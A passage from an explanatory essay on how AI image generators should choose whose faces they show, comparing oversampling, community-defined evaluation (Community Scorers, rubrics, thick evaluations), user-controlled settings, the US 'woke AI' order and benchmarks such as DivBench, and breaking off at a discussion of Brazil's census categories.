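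Another objection, which applies even to very large sets, is that pictures matching a profession's present members reproduce the effects of whatever kept other people out. Adobe puts women's share of India's 63 million small and medium-sized businesses at 20.5%. If pictures of Indian business owners matched that share, four pictures in a row would show only men about 40% of the time, and girls would keep seeing business owners shown mostly as men. *Addressing bias in models*, a guide from Pruna AI, which makes tools for running AI models, advises developers to choose weights that encourage balance rather than copy existing inequalities.

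Caste makes the problem worse, because images of street cleaners that matched the workforce would keep showing Dalits in that job. Those images could be statistically accurate and still strengthen the stereotype.

A defender of local matching can reply that the reference population should be everyone who lives in a place, not the members of each profession. About half of the business owners in the pictures would then be women. This is a reasonable choice, but it gives up part of the argument from accuracy, because the pictures would no longer show who owns businesses in India now. The general population also reflects past exclusion. Some minorities are small because a state expelled or killed many of their members.

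Whether images should match the local population depends partly on their purpose. A report on discrimination in lending should show how few business owners are women, while a brochure encouraging schoolgirls to start businesses has good reason to show more women. A generator usually can't distinguish between these uses.

### Oversampling and counting over many requests

Oversampling means deliberately showing some groups more often than their population share. Developers can set the shares they want with Fair Diffusion or with the methods in two other papers. *PreciseDebias* rewrites generic prompts, and *Fully Unsupervised Self-debiasing of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) steers the image model itself.

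Oversampling can prevent sets of pictures that show only the majority, and it loses only a little accuracy. Suppose a developer reserves one picture in every set of four for an Indian who isn't Hindu. Non-Hindus would then make up 25% of the pictures, compared with 20% of the population. But if the developer fills the reserved place in proportion to the census, Sikhs would appear in about 8.5% of the sets, barely more than the 6.6% expected by chance.

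The developer could instead rotate the reserved place equally among the census's six non-Hindu categories, giving each about 4.2% of the pictures. The Jain share of the pictures would be about ten times the Jain share of the population, but the Muslim share would fall from 14.2% to 4.2%. A rule meant to protect minorities would make the largest one much less visible. A minimum for small groups works better if the extra places come from the majority.

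The other reply is to match the population over many requests instead of within each set. Adobe seems to have meant something like this by "discoverable representation", which means that users can see diversity within a reasonable percentage of outputs. In *DebiasPI*, Bonna and colleagues (2025) built a system that could support this. It tracks which traits have appeared, by examining the image model's internal state or classifying the finished pictures, and then steers the next pictures towards under-represented traits. They used it to produce equal shares by race and gender in pictures for news headlines, but users can set other shares.

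With random selection, it takes 149 pictures, or 38 requests of four pictures each, to have a 95% chance of including at least one person from a group that makes up 2% of the population. A system that kept count of the groups it had shown could include that group once in every 50 pictures, or about every 12 or 13 requests. But it would have to keep a separate count for each user. If it counted everyone's requests together, the total could match the population while many users saw only the majority.

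Oversampling answers the objection from past exclusion because it changes the target. Counting over many requests doesn't answer it, because if the target for business owners is 20.5% women, a longer count only makes the generator reach that figure more reliably.

The system also has to keep a separate count for each subject, such as doctors or street vendors. With one count for all prompts, a generator could draw Muslims as street vendors and Hindus as doctors and still match the census. With separate counts, though, a user might have to generate 50 pictures of doctors, rather than 50 of people in general, before one showed a Sikh.

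## The case for letting communities define how they are shown

Under locally defined pluralism, members of a place or community decide which groups and details matter most in pictures of them, and the developer works towards the goal they set. For example, Sikhs can tell the developer which pictures of them would be offensive and which differences among them a picture ought to capture, whereas a census shows only how many Sikhs live in a place.

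*The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI* (Qadri, Díaz and colleagues, 2025) describes a workshop in which a Kashmiri woman gave a good reason for letting communities define how they are shown. She pointed out that attempts at diversity in rich countries often mean including Muslims, who are the majority in Kashmir, so what counts as diversity in those countries "might actually be monotony in my area". When she asked a generator for a Kashmiri woman, she wanted to see Muslims without hijabs and women who weren't Muslim. A developer could learn Kashmir's religious make-up from the census, but the census doesn't record who wears a hijab.

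### What people in the pictures have asked for

The South Asian focus groups in *AI's Regimes of Representation* discussed their hopes for image generators as well as the failures they had noticed. Above all, they wanted control over how their communities were shown. A Pakistani participant asked why people couldn't imagine "a more authentic world that our communities can build ourselves". An Indian participant wanted the stories to come from places that had never had the resources to tell them. Some were optimistic that generators might draw attention to folk art that few people would otherwise notice, and that South Asians on TikTok had already shown how varied their portrayals of themselves could be.

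But people don't always want a more accurate generator. One generator failed to produce a print in the style of kalamkari, a traditional Indian way of decorating cloth. An Indian participant thought success might have been worse, because easy imitations could push the people who practise such crafts further into obscurity. Researchers could not have learned of this preference by measuring the images' accuracy or diversity.

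Another participant, from Pakistan, wondered whether it was "better to just opt out". She argued that there was already too much one-sided media for a generator trained on it ever to be representative. The objection is serious, but opting out would be difficult. If a community withdrew its own pictures from the training data, users could still type its name, and the generator would have only outsiders' pictures to draw on. To prevent this, the developer would also have to refuse prompts that name the community, which would remove it from generated images altogether. People in the same community might disagree about whether that was better than being shown badly.

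### Thick evaluations

Qadri and colleagues borrow the word "thick" from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. A thin description of a wink is just that someone closed one eye, while a thick description includes what the wink meant, such as a shared secret or a joke at somebody's expense. Most automatic tests of generated pictures are thin because they check for visible things such as a landmark or a skin tone. A thick evaluation involves asking people who know the place what the picture means to them.

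The team worked with 37 people, 15 from India and 11 each from Pakistan and Sri Lanka. The participants wrote prompts about their own lives and commented on the resulting pictures alone. They then met for about four hours to discuss the pictures and try out new prompts. The researchers deliberately left "good" and "representation" undefined, and afterwards sorted the comments into five kinds of judgement:

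- *Incorrectness* concerns things with one real form. Sri Lankans couldn't get a correct picture of the Lotus Tower, their country's tallest structure.
- *Missingness* is the absence of things that give a place its character. A Sri Lankan noticed that no picture included a beach, although the country is an island.
- *Specificity* is whether a detail belongs to the right subculture, such as a Marathi sari and not a more generic northern one.
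- *Coherence* is whether the parts of a picture fit together. One picture showed people boating at a gurdwara, a Sikh place of worship, where nobody would do so.
- *Connotation* is what a picture suggests. Many Pakistani men have beards, but when every man in the pictures had one, participants saw a Western stereotype.

A developer could automate a check on the Lotus Tower. The other four kinds of judgement depend increasingly on local experience, which participants couldn't always put into words. Several could only say that a picture had the wrong "vibe".

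Participants also disagreed about what they wanted. In the Pakistani workshop, one person asked whether pictures of their cities should leave out the electricity poles, then decided that would be inaccurate. Another defended pictures of women in traditional clothes because only a small minority dressed otherwise. A third replied that one picture in four could show a woman from "a modern society". This suggestion is a simple diversity target, with a group, a share and a set size, and it came out of an argument between two people who knew the place.

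Being from a country doesn't make someone an expert on all of it. A participant from Skardu, in Pakistan's mountainous north, said people there celebrate the spring festival of Nauroz with egg-breaking contests. Another participant had never heard of the festival in Lahore or Karachi. A developer who consulted only people from those cities would have missed the festival.

The main weakness of thick evaluation is that it doesn't produce a score, so a developer can't easily use it to compare two versions of a generator. Qadri and colleagues want it to complement automatic tests, and they leave how developers should use the results to later research. A group centred on Microsoft Research has come closest to answering that question.

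### How a community builds a library

For *Engaging Communities Meaningfully in Defining Disability Representation for AI Image Generation*, Thieme, Marques and colleagues (2026) worked with three organisations: one that supports people with vision impairments in Kenya, one that represents Kenyans of short stature, and one that represents people with dwarfism in the United States. Each had a project lead who worked on the project three days a week for three months. The leads began with photographs because, in early trials, people asked to define good representation in words gave abstract answers such as "independence".

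1. Each lead pinned up about ten photographs that represented the community well, and explained what made them good and what outsiders should learn from them.
2. The lead turned the main themes into a mock magazine with a cover and about five feature pages. Each page had one main picture and three supporting ones.
3. The lead took the themes to members. The Kenyan vision organisation held a day-long workshop with 16 people, the short-stature organisation consulted 57, and the American one met with board members and committee chairs.
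4. The lead collected 400 photographs, which together form a Community Library. The suggested plan was five themes with four sub-themes each, or about 20 photographs per sub-theme.
5. For each photograph, the lead wrote why it was a good representation and drew boxes around as many as five important people, animals or objects. A language model turned the explanation into a prompt for an image generator.

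One photograph shows a blind shop owner arranging her shelves with a sighted assistant. The lead explained that the owner's system helps her remember where everything is, and that the picture shows her independence and business skill. An ordinary caption would probably mention only a woman, some shelves and a shop.

Consulting members changed the results. People at the vision workshop, all from Nairobi, worried that pictures of rural life would reinforce stereotypes, but they also recognised that rural members might want to see themselves shown. The lead proposed asking rural members and looking for a compromise. He had assumed that people with vision impairments didn't farm, but he met many who did on visits to the countryside and added farming as a sub-theme. This supports consulting members, but it also shows that even a well-informed insider can be wrong about the community.

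The representation people wanted sometimes included unflattering pictures. The American lead discussed "separation staring", her term for the way people of average height gawk at people with dwarfism. She was open to pictures of a future without it, but would also feel validated if some pictures showed it, because it is part of her community's history.

### Two groups with the same condition

The two dwarfism organisations offer a rare chance to compare goals for the same trait in different countries. The American organisation emphasised family, celebration and friendship, while the Kenyan one put education at the centre because it lets people take a fuller part in life. Both included work, but the American lead wanted to show people doing ordinary jobs, while the Kenyan lead wanted to show professional achievement and leaders such as politicians, as well as bartenders and tea pickers. The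 Kenyan lead preferred the term "people of short stature", and the American lead preferred "people with dwarfism".

The Kenyan and American leads differed most over diversity. The Kenyan lead took it to mean the cultures of the country's 42 tribes, including their languages, traditional clothes and objects, while the American lead took it to mean ages, races, family types and the roughly 400 types of dwarfism. A developer who used the American list in Kenya could show many ages and body types and still dress everyone in the clothes of one tribe. A developer using the Kenyan list in America would look for differences that hardly exist there.

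Each lead's preferences may partly reflect the organisation rather than the country. The American organisation's members are mainly families, which could explain the emphasis on family, and the Kenyan organisation runs training programmes. One organisation per country isn't enough to separate the two. The consultations also missed some people, including the LGBTQ group within the American organisation and elderly members of the Kenyan short-stature group.

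### Teaching a model to predict the ratings

A library of photographs alone can't show whether a new generated picture is good. *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) describes how researchers used the three libraries to train models that rate pictures automatically. They gave 100 prompts from each library to each of three generators (Imagen 4 Ultra, GPT-Image-1 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo), which produced about 300 pictures per community. Each community's lead then rated that community's pictures from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good).

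The leads gave one overall rating because they found it hard to separate representation from image quality. They also found it hard to decide whether making a disabled adult look like a child was worse than leaving out the disability. A single rating also let them decide which errors to overlook. The Kenyan vision lead would rate a picture highly if it showed a blind pupil respectfully, with hands on the braille machine and classmates nearby, even if the machine was slightly wrong.

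The researchers fine-tuned a fairly small multimodal language model, which accepts pictures and text, to predict each lead's ratings. They trained a separate version, called a Community Scorer, for each community. To test it, they wrote 40 new prompts, such as "A person with dwarfism cooking", made new pictures and asked the same lead to rate them.

They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that compares pictures two at a time. A pair is concordant if the scorer and the lead agree on which picture is better, and discordant if they disagree. If *C* and *D* are the numbers of concordant and discordant pairs, and no pictures are tied,

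τ = (*C* − *D*) ÷ (*C* + *D*)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relationship.

| Method | Kenya, vision impairment | Kenya, short stature | United States, dwarfism |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.13 |
| LLaVAScore | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| Same model without the ratings | −0.05 | −0.06 | 0.00 |
| Community Scorer | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

CLIPScore and LLaVAScore are existing measures of how well a picture matches its prompt. The Community Scorer did best for every community. Setting ties aside, a τ of 0.50 means the scorer and the lead agreed on about 75% of pairs, and a τ of 0.22 means they agreed on about 61%, compared with 50% for guessing.

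Training on the ratings clearly improved the model, since its advantage over the untrained version was statistically significant for all three communities. Its advantage over LLaVAScore, the strongest existing measure overall, is less certain. The *p*-values were 0.19, 0.08 and 0.03, and none fell below the threshold of about 0.017 that the researchers used to keep the overall risk of a false positive near 5% across three comparisons. The model was ahead each time and the samples were small (90 to 120 pictures per community), so I expect a larger test would confirm at least some advantage.

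The Kenyan vision lead rated some pictures again six months later, and the agreement between the two sets of ratings gives an idea of how well any model could do. On a different measure, weighted kappa, where 1 is again perfect agreement, the two sets scored 0.54. The scorer reached only 0.24 against the lead's ratings of the test pictures, so it had considerable room for improvement. The lead had lowered several ratings after noticing mistakes such as a blindfold or a cane in the wrong setting. A scorer trained on the first ratings would have learned to overlook some of those mistakes.

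The researchers also tried the scorers as filters that kept only pictures with a predicted rating of 4 or 5. The untrained model let through 95% to 100% of the pictures the leads had rated poor. The Community Scorers let through 20% to 50% of them, but kept only 69% to 90% of the good pictures. If half of the original pictures were poor, poor ones would make up between 18% and 42% of those the Community Scorers kept. That would be a real improvement for users, but at the upper end they would still see many poor pictures.

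The scorers' ability to catch the worst pictures is unproven. To protect the leads, disability experts first removed images they considered clearly offensive, such as a blind person in a blindfold or a person with dwarfism drawn as an elf. Some slipped through, including the blindfold image in the repeat ratings. The precaution was humane, but it meant that people outside the three organisations were the first to decide what was demeaning.

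### Whether a scorer works for another community

The researchers could use the two dwarfism scorers to test directly whether a standard carries over between countries. Both leads rated pictures made from the same 40 test prompts, so the researchers could run the Kenyan scorer on the pictures the American lead rated, and vice versa. If each scorer did about as well on the other community's pictures as the scorer trained for that community, one standard might serve both. Much worse results would strengthen the case for separate standards.

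*Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* shows that a model improves when it learns from a community's ratings, but it does not test whether the ratings have to come from that community. Some of the improvement may come from learning to avoid flaws that both leads would penalise, such as wrong body proportions.

The test would take little extra work, since the researchers have already trained the scorers and collected the ratings. But it would miss disagreement about how often to show each scene, because the shared prompts fix the scene in advance. For example, the leads could agree on what a good picture of a politician with dwarfism looks like and still disagree about how often to show politicians.

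### Written rules instead of ratings

A Community Scorer outputs a number without an explanation. In *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026) tried a more transparent method. They held hour-long workshops with ten blind or low-vision people in the UK, nine people from Tamil Nadu and eight from Kerala, both in southern India. Each group discussed pictures of two objects, and the researchers turned the comments into yes-or-no questions. A picture of a guide cane, for example, must show a long, partly white stick with a tip and no crooked handle. A picture passes only if it meets every requirement.

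Some requirements express a preference rather than a fact. Braille notetakers, electronic devices for reading and writing notes by touch, can have an ordinary keyboard or a braille one. Blind participants preferred pictures with the braille keyboard because it emphasised tactile culture and supported their campaign for public investment in accessible technology. Even a language model that knew everything about the device couldn't have made that choice for them.

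When Johnson and colleagues asked GPT-4o to write its own requirements for a braille notetaker, it included a display for visual feedback, which would be useless to a blind person. Its requirements for the Kasavu sari, a white and gold garment from Kerala, were much closer to the community's. Developers may therefore have less need for workshops on things that language models already describe accurately, though they would still have to ask communities about their preferences.

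The researchers then had GPT-4o apply the community's rules to 50 generated pictures of each object. Its judgments matched a researcher's for 78% to 88% of the pictures. But so few pictures passed that rejecting every one would have matched the researcher more often for four of the six objects and equally often for a fifth. For the Mridangam, a South Indian drum, only 10% of the pictures passed, so rejecting them all would have given 90% agreement, compared with GPT-4o's 84%. The guide cane was the only object for which GPT-4o did clearly better than rejecting everything.

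Johnson and colleagues left out any requirement that participants strongly disputed, such as whether a cane could have red reflective tape. This makes the rules easier to apply, but the researchers acknowledge that it could favour dominant views. Participants disagreed about 33% of the workshop pictures, even though these showed objects, and disagreement would probably be greater over what a family should look like.

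In *Back to the Communities*, Kiden, Peter and colleagues (2025) present a method that keeps such disagreements visible. They developed it through a literature review and workshops, and involved 59 people from 19 countries in the project. Evaluators give scores and also answer open questions about where a bad depiction might come from and whom it might harm. The team concluded from the workshops that members of a culture should evaluate pictures of it. Evaluators from eight countries then helped validate the method.

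Kiden and colleagues oppose a single universal ranking of generators. They argue that if every developer tries to improve on the same ranking, every system may end up excluding the same people. Their approach preserves more information than a Community Scorer, but a developer would have to interpret that information and decide what to change.

### Looking for failures

Communities can also define what a generator should avoid. Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues (2026), in *Going PLACES*, worked with universities in Ghana, Nigeria and the Indian regions of Karnataka and Punjab to organise red teaming. They focused on secondary cities, held training workshops and collected more than 26,000 examples of failures. Each example includes the prompt, the picture and an explanation of the harm.

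The examples included pictures that violated religious norms, ignored local customs or contained symbols that local people found ominous. Existing safety rules didn't fully cover these harms because developers had designed the rules largely around Western expectations. A filter for nudity or violence won't catch a picture that offends only people who know the custom it breaks.

Red teaming covers the extreme cases that the Community Scorers weren't designed to catch, but it requires people to look at pictures that may demean them, which is partly why Thieme and colleagues avoided it. Red teaming also produces a list of things not to show, and a generator could avoid everything on it and still draw the same inoffensive person every time.

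### What it would cost

People's time is a much larger expense than computing for the Community Scorers. Training each one took about two to three and a half hours on a single graphics processor, while each lead worked three days a week for three months, or about 39 days. That doesn't include the time of the members they consulted, the people who gave photographs or the researchers who supported them.

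If each of the 48 Indian categories of religion, caste, region and gender needed its own library, the leads would spend about 1,900 days on the work, or roughly eight years for one person. A large company could easily pay for that, but it would be much harder to repeat the process for the thousands of communities that a worldwide generator depicts. Johnson and colleagues don't consider their own method feasible on that scale.

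Finding someone to ask may be harder than finding the money. The three disability organisations had members, regular meetings and ways of settling disputes. Tens of millions of Tamils have no comparable organisation, and a caste may have several rival ones. It is also unclear whether one person should speak for a community at all. The work also needs updating, because customs change and each new generator makes different mistakes from the three the leads rated.

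Developers could reduce the work by asking communities for less at first. Johnson and colleagues suggest having a few community members check rules written by a language model, and holding full workshops only where the rules are badly wrong. The Community Scorers also improved with even a small number of ratings. These shortcuts would help most with wrong details, but would be less likely to reveal something like the missing farmers, which the Kenyan lead discovered only by travelling.

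### Preferred pictures and varied pictures

A Community Scorer rates one picture at a time, so it doesn't measure how varied a set is. Ten nearly identical pictures of a blind girl reading braille in a classroom could all get a 5. The researchers acknowledge that their method doesn't address diversity and that developers would have to measure it separately.

Filtering by preference could reduce variety. Suppose a generator produces 60 city scenes and 40 rural ones, and a scorer accepts 90% of the city scenes but only half of the rural ones. That would leave 54 city scenes and 20 rural ones, so the rural share would fall from 40% to 27%. Nobody has shown that the Kenyan scorer does this, but it is worth checking given the dispute over rural pictures.

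The libraries contain some of the information that the scorers lack. Aiming for about 20 photographs per sub-theme sets a target of equal shares across a list that the community wrote. A developer could generate many pictures, discard those the scorer rejects, and choose from the rest so that every sub-theme appears. The leads would have to confirm the shares first, because Thieme and colleagues proposed the even split to suit AI training. The finished vision library had only seven photographs on the digital economy and 13 on farming, partly because suitable ones were hard to find.

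Letting communities define how they are shown would work for a prompt such as "a blind person in Kenya", which identifies the community to consult. When the prompt is just "a firefighter", each community could describe how its own firefighters should look, but none could decide alone how many of the pictures should show them, because a larger share for one community leaves less for the others.

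## The case for having no default target

Some people think developers shouldn't decide how often each group appears. In their view, a generator should have no diversity target and should follow the request, respect any facts the request refers to, and vary the people it shows only when the user asks for variety.

### Reasons to leave it to the user

Unlike the developer, the user usually knows what a picture is for. *DiffusionWorldViewer* (De Simone, Satyanarayan and colleagues, 2023) describes a designer who was illustrating a presentation for children interested in science and knew that Black and Southeast Asian children would attend. A target based on the world's population or the designer's country would not have accounted for that audience.

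Hidden changes to a prompt can also mislead people. When a language model adds ethnicities to a prompt without showing the user, the user can't tell whether the ethnic mix in the pictures comes from the request, the training data or a company policy. A small firm that asks for "our team at work" could unintentionally publish a picture of a workforce much more mixed than its own.

Any default also favours one idea of fairness. Equal shares, world-population shares and local shares each rest on a moral argument, and a company that builds one into its product applies it to users who may reject it. De Simone and colleagues let 18 people from ten countries choose their own targets. Five chose the make-up of the US population and five specified the groups they wanted. Four couldn't decide between US shares and equal shares because they weren't sure whether pictures should show the real world or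 an ideal one. People also chose differently for different prompts.

### The US order on "woke AI"

The US government has applied a version of this view to the AI it buys. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an executive order that President Donald Trump signed on July 23, 2025, gives as its first example a major AI model, evidently Gemini, that changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings in the images it generated.

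The order counts "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs" as a form of "diversity, equity, and inclusion", or DEI. It requires federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. *Truth-seeking* requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and prioritize historical accuracy. *Ideological neutrality* forbids developers from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgments into a model's outputs, unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily find out about them.

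Under that exception, vendors can comply by disclosing, for example, the model's system prompt (its standing instructions) or its evaluations. A company that published its diversity target might therefore satisfy the order, which is closer to a ban on hidden defaults than a ban on all defaults. Because the order covers what developers do "intentionally", it also restricts deliberate corrections more than unintended biases, such as a tendency to draw white doctors that a model has learned from the web. Brookings' *Trump's executive orders politicize AI* contrasts the order with President Biden's earlier one, which warned that irresponsible uses of AI had intensified existing inequities.

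Despite the opening example, the order's requirements cover language models. The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), the December 11 guidance, tells agencies to write the two principles into new contracts for language models. For image tools, agencies decide whether the requirements apply and use the guidance "where practicable" to choose what documentation to request. The rules could still affect image generation indirectly, because a language model revises the prompts, but neither document mentions that step.

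The order and guidance remain in force, but agencies have applied them differently. The Department of Energy (2026) issued an acquisition letter on the principles in May. The Pentagon sent its buyers contract templates on October 20 and called compliance mandatory, according to Harper (2026) in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*. The General Services Administration, which arranges purchases for many agencies, has softened its wording. Its new contract clause mostly drops the term "unbiased AI principles" and no longer bans ideological judgments, according to Will (2026) in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. Contractors must make "reasonable efforts" to have their models respond factually, and the government may test for "unsolicited ideological content".

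That clause took effect on October 19, and a formal rulemaking will follow, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. The Office of Management and Budget's guidance expires in December 2027 unless the office extends it.

### Measuring over-diversification

Some generators do fail in the way the order describes, but most err in the other direction. *Beyond Overcorrection* (Friedrich, Welsch and colleagues, 2025) tested nine generators with DivBench, a benchmark of 60 prompts. Twenty prompts leave gender and race open, such as "farmer" and "CEO". Another twenty fix the gender, such as "nun" and "pope", and the last twenty fix the race, such as "samurai" and "Maasai person". Each generator made 100 pictures per prompt. A model that can interpret images then classified the people as female or male, and as African, East Asian, Indian or Western.

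DivBench uses two main scores. Precision is the share of the groups shown that are correct for the prompt, so it falls when a generator varies people wrongly. Recall is the share of the correct groups that the generator shows, so it falls when a generator varies people too little. Here is how a generator would score if it drew farmers from only two racial groups and some Maasai people as Western:

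| Prompt | Correct groups | Groups shown | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Farmer" | All four | East Asian, Western | 2 ÷ 2 = 100% | 2 ÷ 4 = 50% |
| "Maasai person" | African | African, Western | 1 ÷ 2 = 50% | 1 ÷ 1 = 100% |

Nearly all the generators had high precision, but most had low recall. Adobe's Firefly had the highest recall and the lowest precision, so it varied people most and made the most mistakes. It still came first on the F1 score, which weights precision and recall equally. Someone who thinks depicting a Maasai person as Western is a worse error than showing too narrow a range of farmers would rank the generators differently.

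Friedrich and colleagues then tried three ways of adding variety to Stable Diffusion 3.5. The simplest steered pictures towards random genders and races whatever the prompt, and it often varied people wrongly. The other two first had a language model, Llama 3, complete a sentence about the gender and descent of the person in the prompt several times, and took the majority answer. One used that answer to decide when to steer the picture, and the other wrote it into the prompt.

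Rewriting the prompt in this way gave the best precision and recall, ahead of both Firefly and unmodified Stable Diffusion. This result is awkward for opponents of default targets, because the system with a target matched the facts better than the one without.

The evidence has limits. The formulas count how many groups appear, not how many pictures show each group. If one picture is enough for a group to count, 97 Western farmers and one from each other group would score perfectly. The racial list is also very coarse. None of its four categories fits an Arab woman, even though "Sheikha" is among the prompts with a fixed race. Like other short lists, it ignores religion and caste.

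Some of the fixed answers are also debatable. The race list includes "roman legionary", although Rome recruited legionaries in North Africa and Syria, and "olympic medal winner", although people of many races have won medals. A rule to "follow the facts" works well for popes, but for many prompts someone has to decide what the facts are.

### The factual cost of diversity instructions

An earlier experiment measured how much a diversity instruction can reduce accuracy. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, compiled 756 cases, each a category of people who took part in a historical event. They used GPT-4o and Wikipedia to record which races or genders were involved. Two people checked 130 of the cases and found about 93% of the labels correct.

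The team asked DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2 to draw these people, with and without an added instruction to make them diverse. Software then checked, for each of seven racial groups, whether the picture matched the historical record on whether the group was present. DALL·E 3's pictures matched the record 64.9% of the time without the instruction and about 56.5% with it. Wan and colleagues report an average loss of factual accuracy of 11.03%.

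But 64.9% is a poor score for pictures made without any added instruction. DALL·E 3's own prompt revision may have caused some of the errors, but Stable Diffusion 2, which has no such step, scored only 63.7%. The classifier probably made mistakes too. Even so, removing a diversity instruction doesn't guarantee historically accurate pictures.

Supplying the facts helped more. When the team used information from Wikipedia to write a more detailed prompt, DALL·E 3 scored about 69% with the diversity instruction still in place. Both generators are now old, and OpenAI's 2025 model matched the company's expectations for 97% of prompts with a fixed answer, so the problem has probably shrunk.

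Later work gives the conflict a mathematical form. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Fact-or-Fair*, consider questions with *k* possible answers, such as which racial group has the highest life expectancy. If a model answers correctly with frequency *a*, its entropy score can't exceed

−[(1 − *a*) log((1 − *a*) ÷ (*k* − 1)) + *a* log *a*] ÷ log *k*

With four groups, a model that is right 90% of the time can score at most 0.31 for variety, and one that is always right scores 0. A model that scores the maximum of 1 is right only a quarter of the time, the same as random guessing.

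The proof applies when the same question has to satisfy both standards, and a good system can usually avoid that. Huang and colleagues themselves separate requests about statistics from requests such as a portrait of the person most likely to shoplift. For requests like the second, they want the model to vary the person instead of applying a statistic to an individual. But their 19 statistics all describe the United States. If a user in Kenya asked for "the facts", the generator would first need a way to determine which country's facts to use.

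### Why leaving the model alone is still a choice

When a user asks for "a doctor", the generator has to draw somebody. Generators produce a picture even when they don't recognise a word. In an example from *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation* (2025), a user types "pagpag", the Tagalog name for a dish made from discarded food, and gets a painting of a woman with a cloud over her face. That user can see that something has gone wrong, but a picture of a white man looks like a normal answer to "a doctor".

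If the developer sets no target, the images follow the model's cultural default, which comes from decisions the user never made, such as the choice of training pictures and filters. One participant in De Simone and colleagues' study summed this up as "A non-choice is a choice." The argument that every default imposes values is sound, but it also applies to an uncorrected model.

Leaving corrections to users also divides the work unequally. De Simone and colleagues learned from earlier conversations with users that many don't think about a model's assumptions until a picture conflicts with their own. In their study, a Polish illustrator asked for "a family dinner", got a family much like her own and expected to make only minimal edits. Eleven of the 18 participants, mostly from outside the West, found that the pictures didn't fit the places they knew. With no default target, these participants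 would have to write longer prompts than the illustrator's to get pictures that fit as well.

Longer prompts don't always work either. A participant who grew up in Kenya asked for a female Maasai warrior herding cattle in Nairobi. The warriors looked right, but they stood on a savanna instead of in front of the city's skyline. The prompt named the gender, the people and the city, but the model still drew a stereotype, as the focus groups found with "Indian woman from South Bombay".

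In tests of several generators, *INFELM* (2025) found that most followed a requested gender fairly well but were much less reliable with skin tone, a gap it attributes to inaccurate captions. Users can therefore usually get a woman firefighter by asking, but getting a Hui or Dalit firefighter depends on whether the model has learned anything about those groups beyond a stereotype.

### Asking the user

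A system could avoid guessing by asking users what they want. *Proactive Agents for Multi-Turn Text-to-Image Generation Under Uncertainty* (2024) describes one that records its estimate of each detail in the intended picture and how uncertain that estimate is. It can then ask about the most uncertain details, using questions that are easy to answer and don't repeat earlier ones. Given "a rabbit near a cat", it might ask what kind of rabbit the user wants.

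Having the system ask about whichever trait is most uncertain could fail where a cultural default is strongest. Suppose the system assigns a 95% probability to the doctor being white and a 50% probability to the rabbit being brown rather than grey. The doctor's race has an entropy of 0.29 bits and the rabbit's colour has 1 bit, so the system asks about the rabbit. A developer could fix this by making the system always ask about certain traits, but the developer would then be choosing those traits.

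Many users also won't have an answer. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026), a simulated user reports no preference whenever the intended picture leaves a detail open. Under the paper's instructions, the system then fills in "the most likely choice" for anything visually important. Asking helps people who care about the answer, but everyone else still gets the default. When a company's software orders thousands of pictures overnight, nobody is there to answer.

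### Visible settings and DiffusionWorldViewer

Settings let users choose a target once instead of answering questions every time. *Who Defines Fairness?* (Nizam and Davis, 2026) presents a system that lets the user pick equal shares, US figures, global figures or a custom target. A language model looks up the figures and gives its sources and a confidence score. In one example for "doctor", it returned 55.2% White, 19.7% Asian, 5.8% Black and 19.3% "Other". For 100 pictures, the system would write about 55, 20, 6 and 19 prompts for those groups and keep a record of the target.

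Because the target is recorded, anybody can see it and dispute it. But when the system finds no reliable figures, as for "a happy person", it defaults to equal shares of six skin types unless the user changes that. So even a system designed to avoid a single idea of fairness needed a default. The team tested it with 36 prompts on four older generators and measured skin tone, so the results don't show whether members of particular ethnic groups would recognize their own group in the pictures.

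DiffusionWorldViewer goes further by showing users the demographics of the model's output. It generates five pictures with Stable Diffusion and charts the gender, race and age that software assigns to the people in them. Users can then choose equal shares or US population shares, select particular groups, or move a slider from the model's usual mix towards equal shares. For each picture, the tool randomly draws a gender, race and age from the chosen mix and steers the picture towards them.

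The charts led some people to think beyond their own needs. The Polish illustrator began to wonder how the model would show other populations, and realised that she mostly drew people who looked like her. This is the best evidence that visible settings can reduce the unequal burden on users, but it comes from a supervised session of under an hour, and most participants were students. The study can't show how many people would open such a panel in ordinary use.

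The editing was unreliable. Six participants said the preset mixes didn't produce what they expected. This is partly unavoidable, because five pictures can't show seven racial groups equally. Participants also saw obvious errors in the race labels. When the designer asked for Black and Southeast Asian children, only two of the five pictures clearly showed Southeast Asian children, and in another the smoke from a beaker turned into somebody's head. Newer generators would probably make fewer of these mistakes.

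Some participants worried about giving users this much control. One feared that people would make demeaning pictures of minorities. Another thought that brands would use the pictures to look diverse without hiring anyone, so a picture can mislead its viewers even when the user chose every detail.

These tools support a modified form of the view. The generator has a default that users can see and change, and it sets that default aside when the request or the facts determine who should appear. This keeps most of the benefits of user control, but the developer still has to choose the starting point and the options. DiffusionWorldViewer's only preset based on a real population was for the United States, and eight participants wanted to choose other places or communities. Its race menu offered only the seven categories on OpenAI's list.

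## Whether categories of identity carry over between societies

A single worldwide target needs a list of groups that makes sense in every country, and people who prefer local goals mostly doubt that such a list exists. Governments have long faced this problem, because a census also has to sort people into groups.

### How four governments classify people

Brazil's census asks for a person's "colour or race" and offers five answers: white (*branca*), black (*preta*), brown (*parda*), yellow (*amarela*, meaning of Asian origin) and indigenous. In 2022, 45.3% of people chose brown, 43.5% white, 10.2% black, 0.6% indigenous and 0.4% yellow. People may base their answer on family origin, skin colour, features or ethnicity, and may understand the five words differently, according to *Censo Demográfico 2022* (2023), the report on the results by the national statistics institute, IBGE.

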